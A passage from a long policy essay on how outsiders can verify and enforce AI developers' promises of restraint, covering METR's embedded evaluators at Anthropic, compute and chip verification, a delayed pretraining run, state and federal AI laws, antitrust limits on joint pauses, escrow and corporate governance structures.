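That estimate bears on whether Anthropic's lead condition now applies, which Anthropic decides for itself. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the study and the policy and thinks Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Without access to internal data, she would have had little basis to challenge Anthropic on this. Her reading isn't conclusive, because the policy requires a doubling and METR's uncertainty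 range extends well below that.

Readers can't check the estimate themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and whether its findings depended on the removed material, but couldn't restore any of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its admission that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

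In an earlier METR pilot with several developers, any company could withdraw without announcement before approving the use of its private information. Readers of the final report therefore couldn't tell whether a missing company had never joined or had left because it disliked what METR was finding. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

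### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit teams of these evaluators and give them offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other companies did. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

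Anthropic acted within about five weeks. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes this access as broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

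The publication terms are better than those of the November study, which was a separate project. METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish, and Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* explains that METR may describe the nature of a cut and say whether it thinks the cut was justified. Readers could then at least learn that METR and Anthropic disagreed.

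METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of Anthropic's three-tier system for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but may also publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish them. A favourable report from the bottom tier is therefore weak evidence, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

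OpenAI has moved more slowly. In mid-October it had promised to embed evaluators but had not yet done so. A review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring and took two people three weeks, so even a short visit can be useful. But people who visit briefly to test one system are unlikely to notice an undisclosed training run.

Six people may also be too few, since Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. A narrow task would also help, because six people can't audit everything Anthropic does but could probably establish whether it has begun a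 very large training run.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is weakest where dismissal is concerned, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner, while the reported terms of METR's access include nothing to stop Anthropic from ending it. METR could tell the public if that happened, which would embarrass the company. But a developer about to break an important promise might accept the embarrassment, and the evaluators would lose their access just when outsiders most needed them to have it.

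Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution warned in September that outside auditing would remain "company-controlled" until companies settled and published its terms. Anthropic has since given up much of its control over publication, but it still chose the evaluator and decided how many people to admit. METR also cannot order anyone to stop. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology makes this point in Rubio-Licht (2026), *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, and argues that companies must also be required to fix what the testers find. OpenAI has backed a bill that would require embedded evaluators.

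### METR's ties to the companies it examines

Some critics don't trust METR to examine Anthropic. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that draws on the New York Post, notes that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and OpenAI colleague of Amodei's. It adds that Karnofsky, METR's former collaborator, is married to Amodei's sister. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports more soberly that industry sceptics think such personal and financial ties would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

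METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and it lists a wide range of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could survive without any one developer's goodwill. It accepts free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. It also depends on developers for access, which may matter more than money because an evaluator has little to evaluate if no company lets it in.

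METR's conduct is a better guide to its independence than its funding is. Its finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace came out two weeks before the company's stock market debut and contrasted awkwardly with Amodei's appeal to slow down, but investors may well have welcomed news that Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR's May review is stronger evidence of independence, because no investor or customer would be pleased to hear that a company hadn't made its case for safety.

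The personal ties remain, and they matter most where an evaluator has to use judgement. Friendship would probably not lead METR to overlook a secret training run, because doing so would ruin its reputation if discovered, but it might make METR more willing to accept that a doubtful case fell within the rules. OpenAI could also fear that METR would treat it more harshly than Anthropic. A second evaluator, chosen by a rival or a government and given the same access, would address both concerns better than assurances from METR.

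### Employees who speak out

Staff know things that evaluators may never think to ask about. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and accused the leading companies of not being nearly careful enough. His essay, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, is mainly about culture, so it is more useful for judging whether a company would keep its word than for establishing whether it has broken a particular promise.

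A large hidden training run would need many people's help, but a company can tell each team only what it needs to know, and an engineer who keeps a cluster running may not know which model is on it. Employees who own shares also have a reason to keep quiet, and those who speak out may lose their jobs. Employees' silence is therefore only modest evidence that nothing is wrong. It could be stronger evidence if evaluators were embedded in the company, because a worried engineer could approach them without having to resign or call a journalist.

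### Chips and electricity

The methods described so far depend on people who might be misled, but physical evidence is harder to fake. A hundred thousand modern AI chips and their cooling draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Utilities measure the power they supply, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate how much computing a site could do, and may notice a large site that nobody declared.

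Electricity use is less informative about what the chips are doing. In pretraining, thousands of chips work in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, while the power used to serve customers follows the time of day. A meter might pick up the difference. But reinforcement learning, like serving customers, involves generating huge numbers of answers, and a developer could run other jobs to smooth out the pattern.

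Attestation would get closer to the answer. A chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software it is running, and an inspector checks the signature. But the same software can train a permitted model or a forbidden one, so inspectors would need more than this record. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep records of its training runs and later have to show that those records account for the snapshots.

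Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly used 5% of its declared chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 90 would include at least one of those chips about 99% of the time. But sampling works only for declared chips. Finding undeclared ones requires tracking chips from the factory to the data centre, and smuggling or renting capacity abroad can defeat that.

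Mauricio Baker and colleagues' 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If the methods were fully independent and each caught a hidden AI run only 40% of the time, at least one would catch it about 95% of the time. Using six methods would lose this advantage if they all relied on the same records and the developer falsified them.

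Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually verify such agreements with confidence, but caution that many of the necessary technologies have not yet been built or tested against a determined cheat. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, also from 2025, Ben Harack and colleagues reach the broadly similar conclusion that verification is feasible for a range of agreements if governments prepare for it seriously. Both reports are about states, which may go to great lengths to deceive one another. A company that wants to convince outsiders can use simpler methods, since it can open its own records to them.

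### What inspection gives away

The access that evaluators need can also do harm. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. For example, inspectors allowed to search any building in Iraq for weapons would also learn how Iraq defends itself.

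An agreement is possible only if a state can safely grant enough access to reassure the other side. Better relations can reduce the access needed, and better inspection methods can reduce it or increase the amount a state can safely grant. Without such changes, two states that both want a limit may still be unable to agree on one.

For an AI company, *s* depends on what the inspector might carry away. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. But an inspector rarely needs the weights. Knowing how much computing each job used is enough to confirm that a company hasn't trained a new model, and a hash can identify a set of weights without revealing them.

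Training methods are harder to protect. A researcher who learns in one conversation that a certain change makes training twice as efficient will still know it after leaving. An evaluator may need the same information to judge how fast a company is moving. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish used this argument to defend the cuts to METR's November study. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing the causes of the speedup could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the dangers METR described.

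He has a point that goes beyond Coe and Vaynman's. A leak of military secrets hurts the state that held them, but a leak of an efficient training method may speed up every developer, which defeats the purpose of the inspection. But McCandlish also admits that the information is commercially sensitive, and outsiders can't see which reason lay behind any particular cut. An evaluator who has read the uncut version can tell them whether the cuts seem reasonable, so METR's right to comment on the cuts under the October terms is valuable.

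Confidential information may also be easier to steal from an evaluator than from the developer. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. A developer can reduce this risk by giving evaluators its own laptops and keeping the data on its own systems, but it can then see what they look at.

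Elon Musk has suggested that rival companies test one another's models. A rival would be a more convincing inspector than METR because it would search eagerly for faults and would be unlikely to go easy on Anthropic out of friendship. But it would also gain the most from anything it learned. It could test a finished model safely enough with the same access customers have, but no company would let a competitor read its training records.

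### Checking a six-week delay

Anthropic's delayed pretraining run is a good case for these methods because the claim is narrow and the events are recent. An outsider would want to establish that the run didn't start before January and that it could have started in November. The records that establish the first point mostly don't establish the second.

| Record | Did the run stay on hold? | Could it have started on time? |
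|---|---|---|
| Training plan, with a hash published before the delay | No help | Shows the intended date, but not readiness |
| Job logs for every cluster, November to January | Yes, if they are complete and honest | Show whether enough chips were working, and what they did instead |
| Cloud invoices and electricity bills | Help to expose missing logs | Show how much capacity was available |
| Chip delivery and installation records | No help | Yes, as far as hardware is concerned |
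| Dated versions of the training data | No help | Yes, if a usable version existed by November |
| Results of small test runs | No help | Show whether the training method was ready |
| Staff transfer records | Weak support | Show whether the team was intact before the decision |
| Minutes of the decision to delay | Weak support | Show which reasons people gave at the time |

Job logs deserve the closest look. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer has 200,000 chips, which can supply about 202 million chip-hours in six weeks. If the logs match customer bills and known research projects for 97% of those hours, about 6 million chip-hours remain unexplained. A run that needs 100,000 chips for 60 days uses 144 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours could supply only about 4% of it. The developer could still use them to make a small start on such a run or to carry out useful experiments.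 The evaluator also has to check that jobs labelled as serving customers really did so.

The logs would also show how much of the six weeks Anthropic recovered by using the chips for post-training.

Readiness is harder to judge because Anthropic changed its preparations as well as the date. According to Mynavi News, it is revising its pretraining data to improve alignment, and its most sensitive models must now use the new restricted clusters. An evaluator might find that neither the data nor the clusters were ready in November. Anthropic would still have had the means to start if it had an older data set and ordinary clusters that it could have used. Waiting to meet a standard it chose for itself would be restraint, unlike waiting for a late delivery of chips. Dated versions of the data and the cluster plans would help an evaluator tell which kind of delay it was.

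Staff records need to be interpreted with similar care. The people Anthropic moved came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. If they left pretraining after the decision to wait, their transfer was part of what Anthropic gave up by waiting, but if they had already left for other reasons, their absence could have caused the delay.

None of this requires new technology. During their autumn study, METR's researchers saw measures of Anthropic's training compute and forecasts for a future model. The six embedded evaluators were in place by mid-October, before the run was due to begin, and may have been able to see the original plan. They could confirm the delay in a page or two, giving the dates and the share of compute they had accounted for, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

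## Whether law, contracts or company structure can bind a developer

An evaluator who catches a developer breaking its word can tell the public but can't order the developer to stop. Many people who want AI development to slow down therefore think restraint will last only if someone outside the company can enforce it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei argued in his November essay that voluntary measures by individual companies are not enough and that only a law can make all of them comply. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, because he doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work in the public interest.

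Amodei worries about what a careful company's rivals will do, while Lifland worries about the company itself. But if a law worked as either hopes, outsiders could rely on a developer's restraint without knowing whether the developer was committed to it.

Critics suspect that the leading companies want such laws for their own benefit. Olson reports that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have repeatedly warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. This would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The technology investor Gavin Baker said he did not want "a few humans in control of intelligence". He thought Amodei was sincere, but he also thought Amodei's proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run.

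The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real regulatory capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. That doesn't answer Baker, since a law passed after an open debate could still leave only a few companies in the market. But a law can bind the companies that profit from it. Taxi owners, for example, benefit when a city limits the number of licences, but they still have to charge the legal fare. The restraint may not last, though, because a company with enough influence to shape a law may also have enough to loosen it later.

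### Laws that mostly require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, but the law does not forbid any model. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

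This gives voluntary frameworks some legal force. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its stricter promises in a separate document. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had added a compliance framework weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban and made the law similar to California's. The amended law sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 appears to be similar. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites analysts at the law firm DLA Piper who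 think a federal draft borrowed from all three states.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. But the Act largely exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, so a developer could train a very dangerous model for its own use with little interference.

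Chinese developers need regulators' approval before they offer many generative AI services to the public. This requirement is closer to a power to forbid than anything in the American state laws, though the regulators have mainly been concerned with political content. It also doesn't cover training.

### A fine compared with the revenue from an early release

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has a turnover of $60 billion a year and that a new model would raise its revenue by 20%, or about $230 million a week. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.8 billion, or about eight weeks of that extra revenue. California's maximum fine for one violation would be about 44 minutes of it. If the developer broke the rules to release the model three months early, it would take in about $3 billion, enough to pay either fine.

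More generally, if a model raises revenue by a share *g*, the fine equals the extra revenue from 0.03 × 52 / *g* weeks. The company's turnover cancels out, so the fine grows with the size of the company but not with how much better the new model is. If the model doubles revenue, the extra revenue covers the fine in about 11 days. Because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover, a company that has since tripled its revenue pays a third as much relative to its current size.

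These figures exaggerate the temptation, since revenue isn't profit and a fined company may also lose customers. But the power to force a model off the market matters more than the fine, because the developer then loses the revenue it broke the rules to get, however large that revenue is. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could have a similar effect, because the state is asking the court to order changes at the company as well as to punish it.

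### Proposals to let governments stop a model

Amodei wants the American government to be able to block a model's training, internal use or release if the model poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Officials would have to follow a defined procedure, so that they couldn't make arbitrary or secret decisions. He also wants companies to remain liable for any damage they cause, even if they comply.

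His plan would also write into law the wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if developers kept to it throughout. Under the same forecasting model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

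These figures are all midpoints of very wide ranges. If they are roughly right, a legal wait is worth far more than the pause that attracted most of the attention. It is still much too short for Lifland, who thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how the law should slow development. Amodei would stop companies from training or using models above certain capability levels until their safeguards had improved enough. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could check that limit largely by counting chips and reading job logs, whereas Amodei's rule would require officials to judge whether safeguards were good enough, and companies would dispute those judgments.

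OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which came out hours after Amodei's essay, doesn't explain what part governments should play in upholding the shared thresholds it proposes, or what should happen to a company that passes one without sufficient safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its own models on perplexity, the measure it prefers, because the scores come from the company's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies.

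OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and calls this a commitment that every frontier developer should make. OpenAI names no penalty for breaking the commitment, so it is a commitment only in the everyday sense.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a more detailed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in Congress in July 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that frontier developers would have to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by Amuse on X that calls for changes to the bill, describes further duties for companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI development. These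 companies would have to hire licensed reviewers to judge whether their frameworks, followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, including risk from models used only internally. The government could also impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent.

The high revenue threshold partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, since the heaviest duties would fall on the largest companies. The newsletter's concern is that if only a few organisations qualify as reviewers and each review takes months, a growing company could run out of money while it waits. Another member of Congress, Josh Gottheimer, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

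### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei writes that the accord also encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators.

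Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president, who has many ways to harm it. That threat depends entirely on what the president wants. Trump has dismissed calls to restrain AI, so he might not object to a company that moved too fast, and his successor may not care about the accord.

### Why developers can't simply agree to pause

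Rival developers could try to bind one another with a contract to pause, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn some kinds of agreement, including those between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. In form, a joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and selling products.

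Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it and notifies other developers, who then pause work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves. If each company decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's products.

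The terms that would make a joint pause credible, such as fixed obligations, verification and penalties, would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an illegal deal. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who aren't buyers or sellers in the market. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by states that needn't follow federal policy.

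Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. If no slowdown or pause follows, outsiders will struggle to tell whether antitrust law was a real obstacle or a convenient excuse. A company could make this clearer by publicly asking regulators for permission to join a specific agreement, and officials could publish guidance on which kinds of pause they would tolerate. Felstead would prefer Congress to require a halt at specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

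### A model of voluntary commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who can choose whether to bind themselves. They race in pairs for a large prize. Working safely is slower and costs more, while working unsafely risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's winnings.

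In this example, unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and carries a 60% risk of disaster. The table shows one developer's average share of the prize, adjusted for how soon the developer finishes. It leaves out income and costs along the way, which are much smaller.

| | The rival works safely | The rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer works safely** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **The developer works unsafely** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

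At this speed, individual and joint interests conflict, as in a prisoner's dilemma, when the risk is between about 33% and 78%. Below that range both developers gain from taking the risk, and above it developers tend to work safely without intervention.

Han and colleagues then let developers agree in advance to work safely. If a developer signs and then works unsafely, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to sign isn't punished, but developers willing to sign will work unsafely when competing with it, so it can't exploit their caution. The simulation has 100 developers, which tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well.

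When the risk was low, most developers declined to sign the agreement and worked unsafely. Across much of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to sign, work safely and punish cheats. When the risk was high, developers mostly worked safely without an agreement. By contrast, an effective penalty for all unsafe work also suppressed risk-taking when the risk was low and developers would have gained from taking it.

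The result depends on strong penalties. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punishing developer's only from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher overtakes the cheat. When punishment slows both sides equally, some cheats survive. Losing speed also deters cheating better than a fixed fine does, because a cheat that falls behind loses the prize however much it is worth.

But the model leaves out much of what makes AI promises hard to enforce. In it, developers always notice when a partner cheats, and the prize never grows during the race. A disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, so Han and colleagues' finding that unsafe work is collectively better at low risk counts the developers' winnings but not anyone else's losses. Few governments would accept a 30% chance of catastrophe on that basis. The model also lets developers slow a rival that breaks an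 agreement, which real developers can't do unless someone else controls the rival's chips.

### Trusts, foundations and shareholders

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given some power over the company to people who don't have a normal investor's interest in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023, can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees could replace directors who broke a promise, but doing so takes time, and they don't run the company from day to day.

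When Anthropic set up the Trust, it allowed a sufficiently large majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. After the company's stock market debut in November, the safety of those powers depends on who holds the votes. If founders and employees who believe in the mission can block a change, the powers are safe for about as long as they keep that belief. They become less safe as these shareholders sell their shares or leave, unless the buyers get fewer votes per share.

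Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. In an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, which for Anthropic would be $40 billion at the $2 trillion valuation observers expected before the listing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. The listing therefore made it much easier to sue Anthropic for neglecting its mission, though courts give directors wide discretion in how they balance profit and purpose.

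Public benefit status is easy to give up. In Delaware, a majority of the votes is enough by default. xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and appoints its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only the mission, not investors' profits, on questions of safety and security. The agreement adds two outside enforcers who don't own shares and whom OpenAI can't dismiss.

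OpenAI's history gives reason to doubt that company structure can bind a developer. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. The cap was meant for a future in which profits became enormous, and OpenAI removed it in its 2025 reorganisation, as that future began to look likely. The board also dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but had to take him back after the staff revolted. A board that tried to stop a very profitable model would probably face even more pressure, since employees now have more money at stake.

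Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nobody else in either company can make them keep a promise of restraint, so outsiders have to judge the founders themselves.

### Liability to investors

UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public. If its prospectus contained a serious falsehood about safety, people who bought those shares could sue for their losses without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If the share price fell 10% when the truth came out, claims could total about $8 billion. Investors can also sue over later statements, but then they generally have to show that the company lied or was reckless.

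This makes it risky for a company to claim falsely that it has paused. But the penalty is for deceiving investors, and a company that openly drops a promise hasn't deceived them. Companies can also stick to vague statements about taking safety seriously, which courts rarely treat as promises that investors could have relied on.

The penalty may also disappear when a developer has the most to gain from breaking its word. Suppose a developer does so secretly and builds a much better model, and its shares double when the news comes out. Investors who held their shares have lost nothing, so they have no damages to claim. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, could still bring a case, but it exists to protect investors, and other people might bear most of the harm.

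### Escrow, rented chips and hardware limits

A developer could also put something valuable in escrow with an independent third party. Patell and Guest, who discuss escrow for states, find several difficulties. If the third party returns the money on a fixed date, an opportunist can wait until then to breach. A sum large enough to deter a breach may be more than anyone will agree to put up. The sum also matters less as powerful AI makes its owner richer.

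A company could reduce this last problem by putting its own shares in escrow, since they gain value as the company does. If a breach would raise the company's value by 10%, its owners would lose money only if they then had to give up more than about 9% of the company. If the breach would double the company's value, they would have to give up more than half, which few owners would agree to risk. In general, the fraction given up must be more than 1 − *V*/*V*′, where *V* is the company's value if it keeps its commitment and *V*′ is its value if it doesn't.

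American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far larger than the harm the other party could expect to suffer. The harm from a broken safety promise might be enormous, but it falls mostly on people outside the contract. The parties can also agree to cancel the contract, so the other party should be someone who wouldn't profit from the breach.

Patell and Guest think chips are promising to put in escrow, since a country could house them abroad and keep using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them after a breach. AI companies already rent much of their computing power, so a cloud provider could agree to cut off a developer when a named evaluator certified a breach. A more valuable model would give the developer more reason to break its commitment, but also more to lose, because it can't sell the model without chips to run it. But cloud providers earn money from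 these customers and sometimes own part of them. Amazon and Google, for example, both supply Anthropic with computing power and have invested in it. A host with no financial stake in the developer would be more reliable, though it might have political interests.

Limits built into the hardware would make a breach impossible instead of just penalising it. A chip might, for example, be unable to join a training run above a certain size without a licence. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the more flexible versions could take several more years to develop. They also point out that a model without an obviously dangerous ability could still help to invent a dangerous technology or build a successor that has that ability.

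Locks on an AI company's chips would restrain the company only if somebody outside it held the key. If the company held the key, the locks would restrain only its engineers. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons similarly stop an individual officer from firing them without authorisation, but they don't restrain the government that owns the weapons, because it holds the codes.

### Who can undo the constraint

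A change in a developer's leaders or owners doesn't cancel the laws or contracts that bind it. They therefore constrain a developer whose aims have changed better than a promise by the current chief executive does. But somebody has the power to remove each of these constraints, and that person's aims may change too.

| Device | Who enforces it? | What does a breach cost? | Does the cost grow with the gain? | Who can undo it? |
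|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State attorneys general | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York | No | State legislatures or Congress; the developer can rewrite its own framework |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | The fine grows only with turnover; the loss from withdrawal grows fully | EU legislators |
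| Amodei's proposed power to block models | A federal agency | Use of the model | Yes | Congress, or officials who decline to use the power |
| White House Accord | Nobody with legal authority | Embarrassment and political trouble | Not reliably | Any company that signed it |
| Anthropic's Trust | Trustees, through the board | Directors may lose their seats | No | A large enough majority of shareholders |
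| OpenAI's foundation | Its directors and two attorneys general | A halted release, or a lawsuit | A halt does | The foundation, if the attorneys general don't object |
| Securities law | Investors and the regulator | Damages for false statements | No, and investors' claims may vanish if the shares rise | The developer, by announcing openly that it has changed course |
| Shares in escrow | The escrow holder | The shares | Partly | The parties to the contract |
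| Rented chips with a cut-off clause | The cloud provider | Computing power | Largely | The provider and the developer together |
| Hardware limits | Whoever holds the key | The breach is impossible unless someone defeats the lock | Not needed while the lock holds | Whoever holds the key |

American state laws are particularly vulnerable because Congress can override them with federal law. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress again to override those it considered too burdensome.

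Obernolte and Trahan's original draft would override for three years, or longer if Congress renewed the provision, state laws on how companies develop AI models. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal law. Developers would still have obligations, possibly stricter ones. But a single vote in Congress could then weaken the rules for the whole country, whereas now a company that wants weaker rules has to persuade several states. Amodei believes federal rules should be a minimum and states should be free to go further, which would leave some protection in place if Congress weakened the federal rules.

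Congress may well change its mind soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also won six more governorships, so states may act before Congress does. The House committee responsible for the FRONTIER Act will get a Democratic chairman in January, probably Frank Pallone, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. The new majorities are still too small to override a presidential veto, and the Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need.

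The same obstacles would protect a strong law once it had passed, because its opponents would also need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal it. Even without a repeal, a president who disliked the law could appoint officials who never blocked a model, or Congress could give the agency too little money to inspect anyone.

A government may also want a developer to abandon its restraint. If China seemed about to overtake the United States, American officials might press a company to build a model that the law forbade. Lifland expects this problem to limit any purely national slowdown, because he thinks the world needs many years to make superintelligence safe and the American lead over China is much shorter. He would use a pause to seek an international agreement. Without such an agreement, a law could restrain a developer through changes of leadership and ownership but stop doing so once the government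 wanted the forbidden model more than the restraint.
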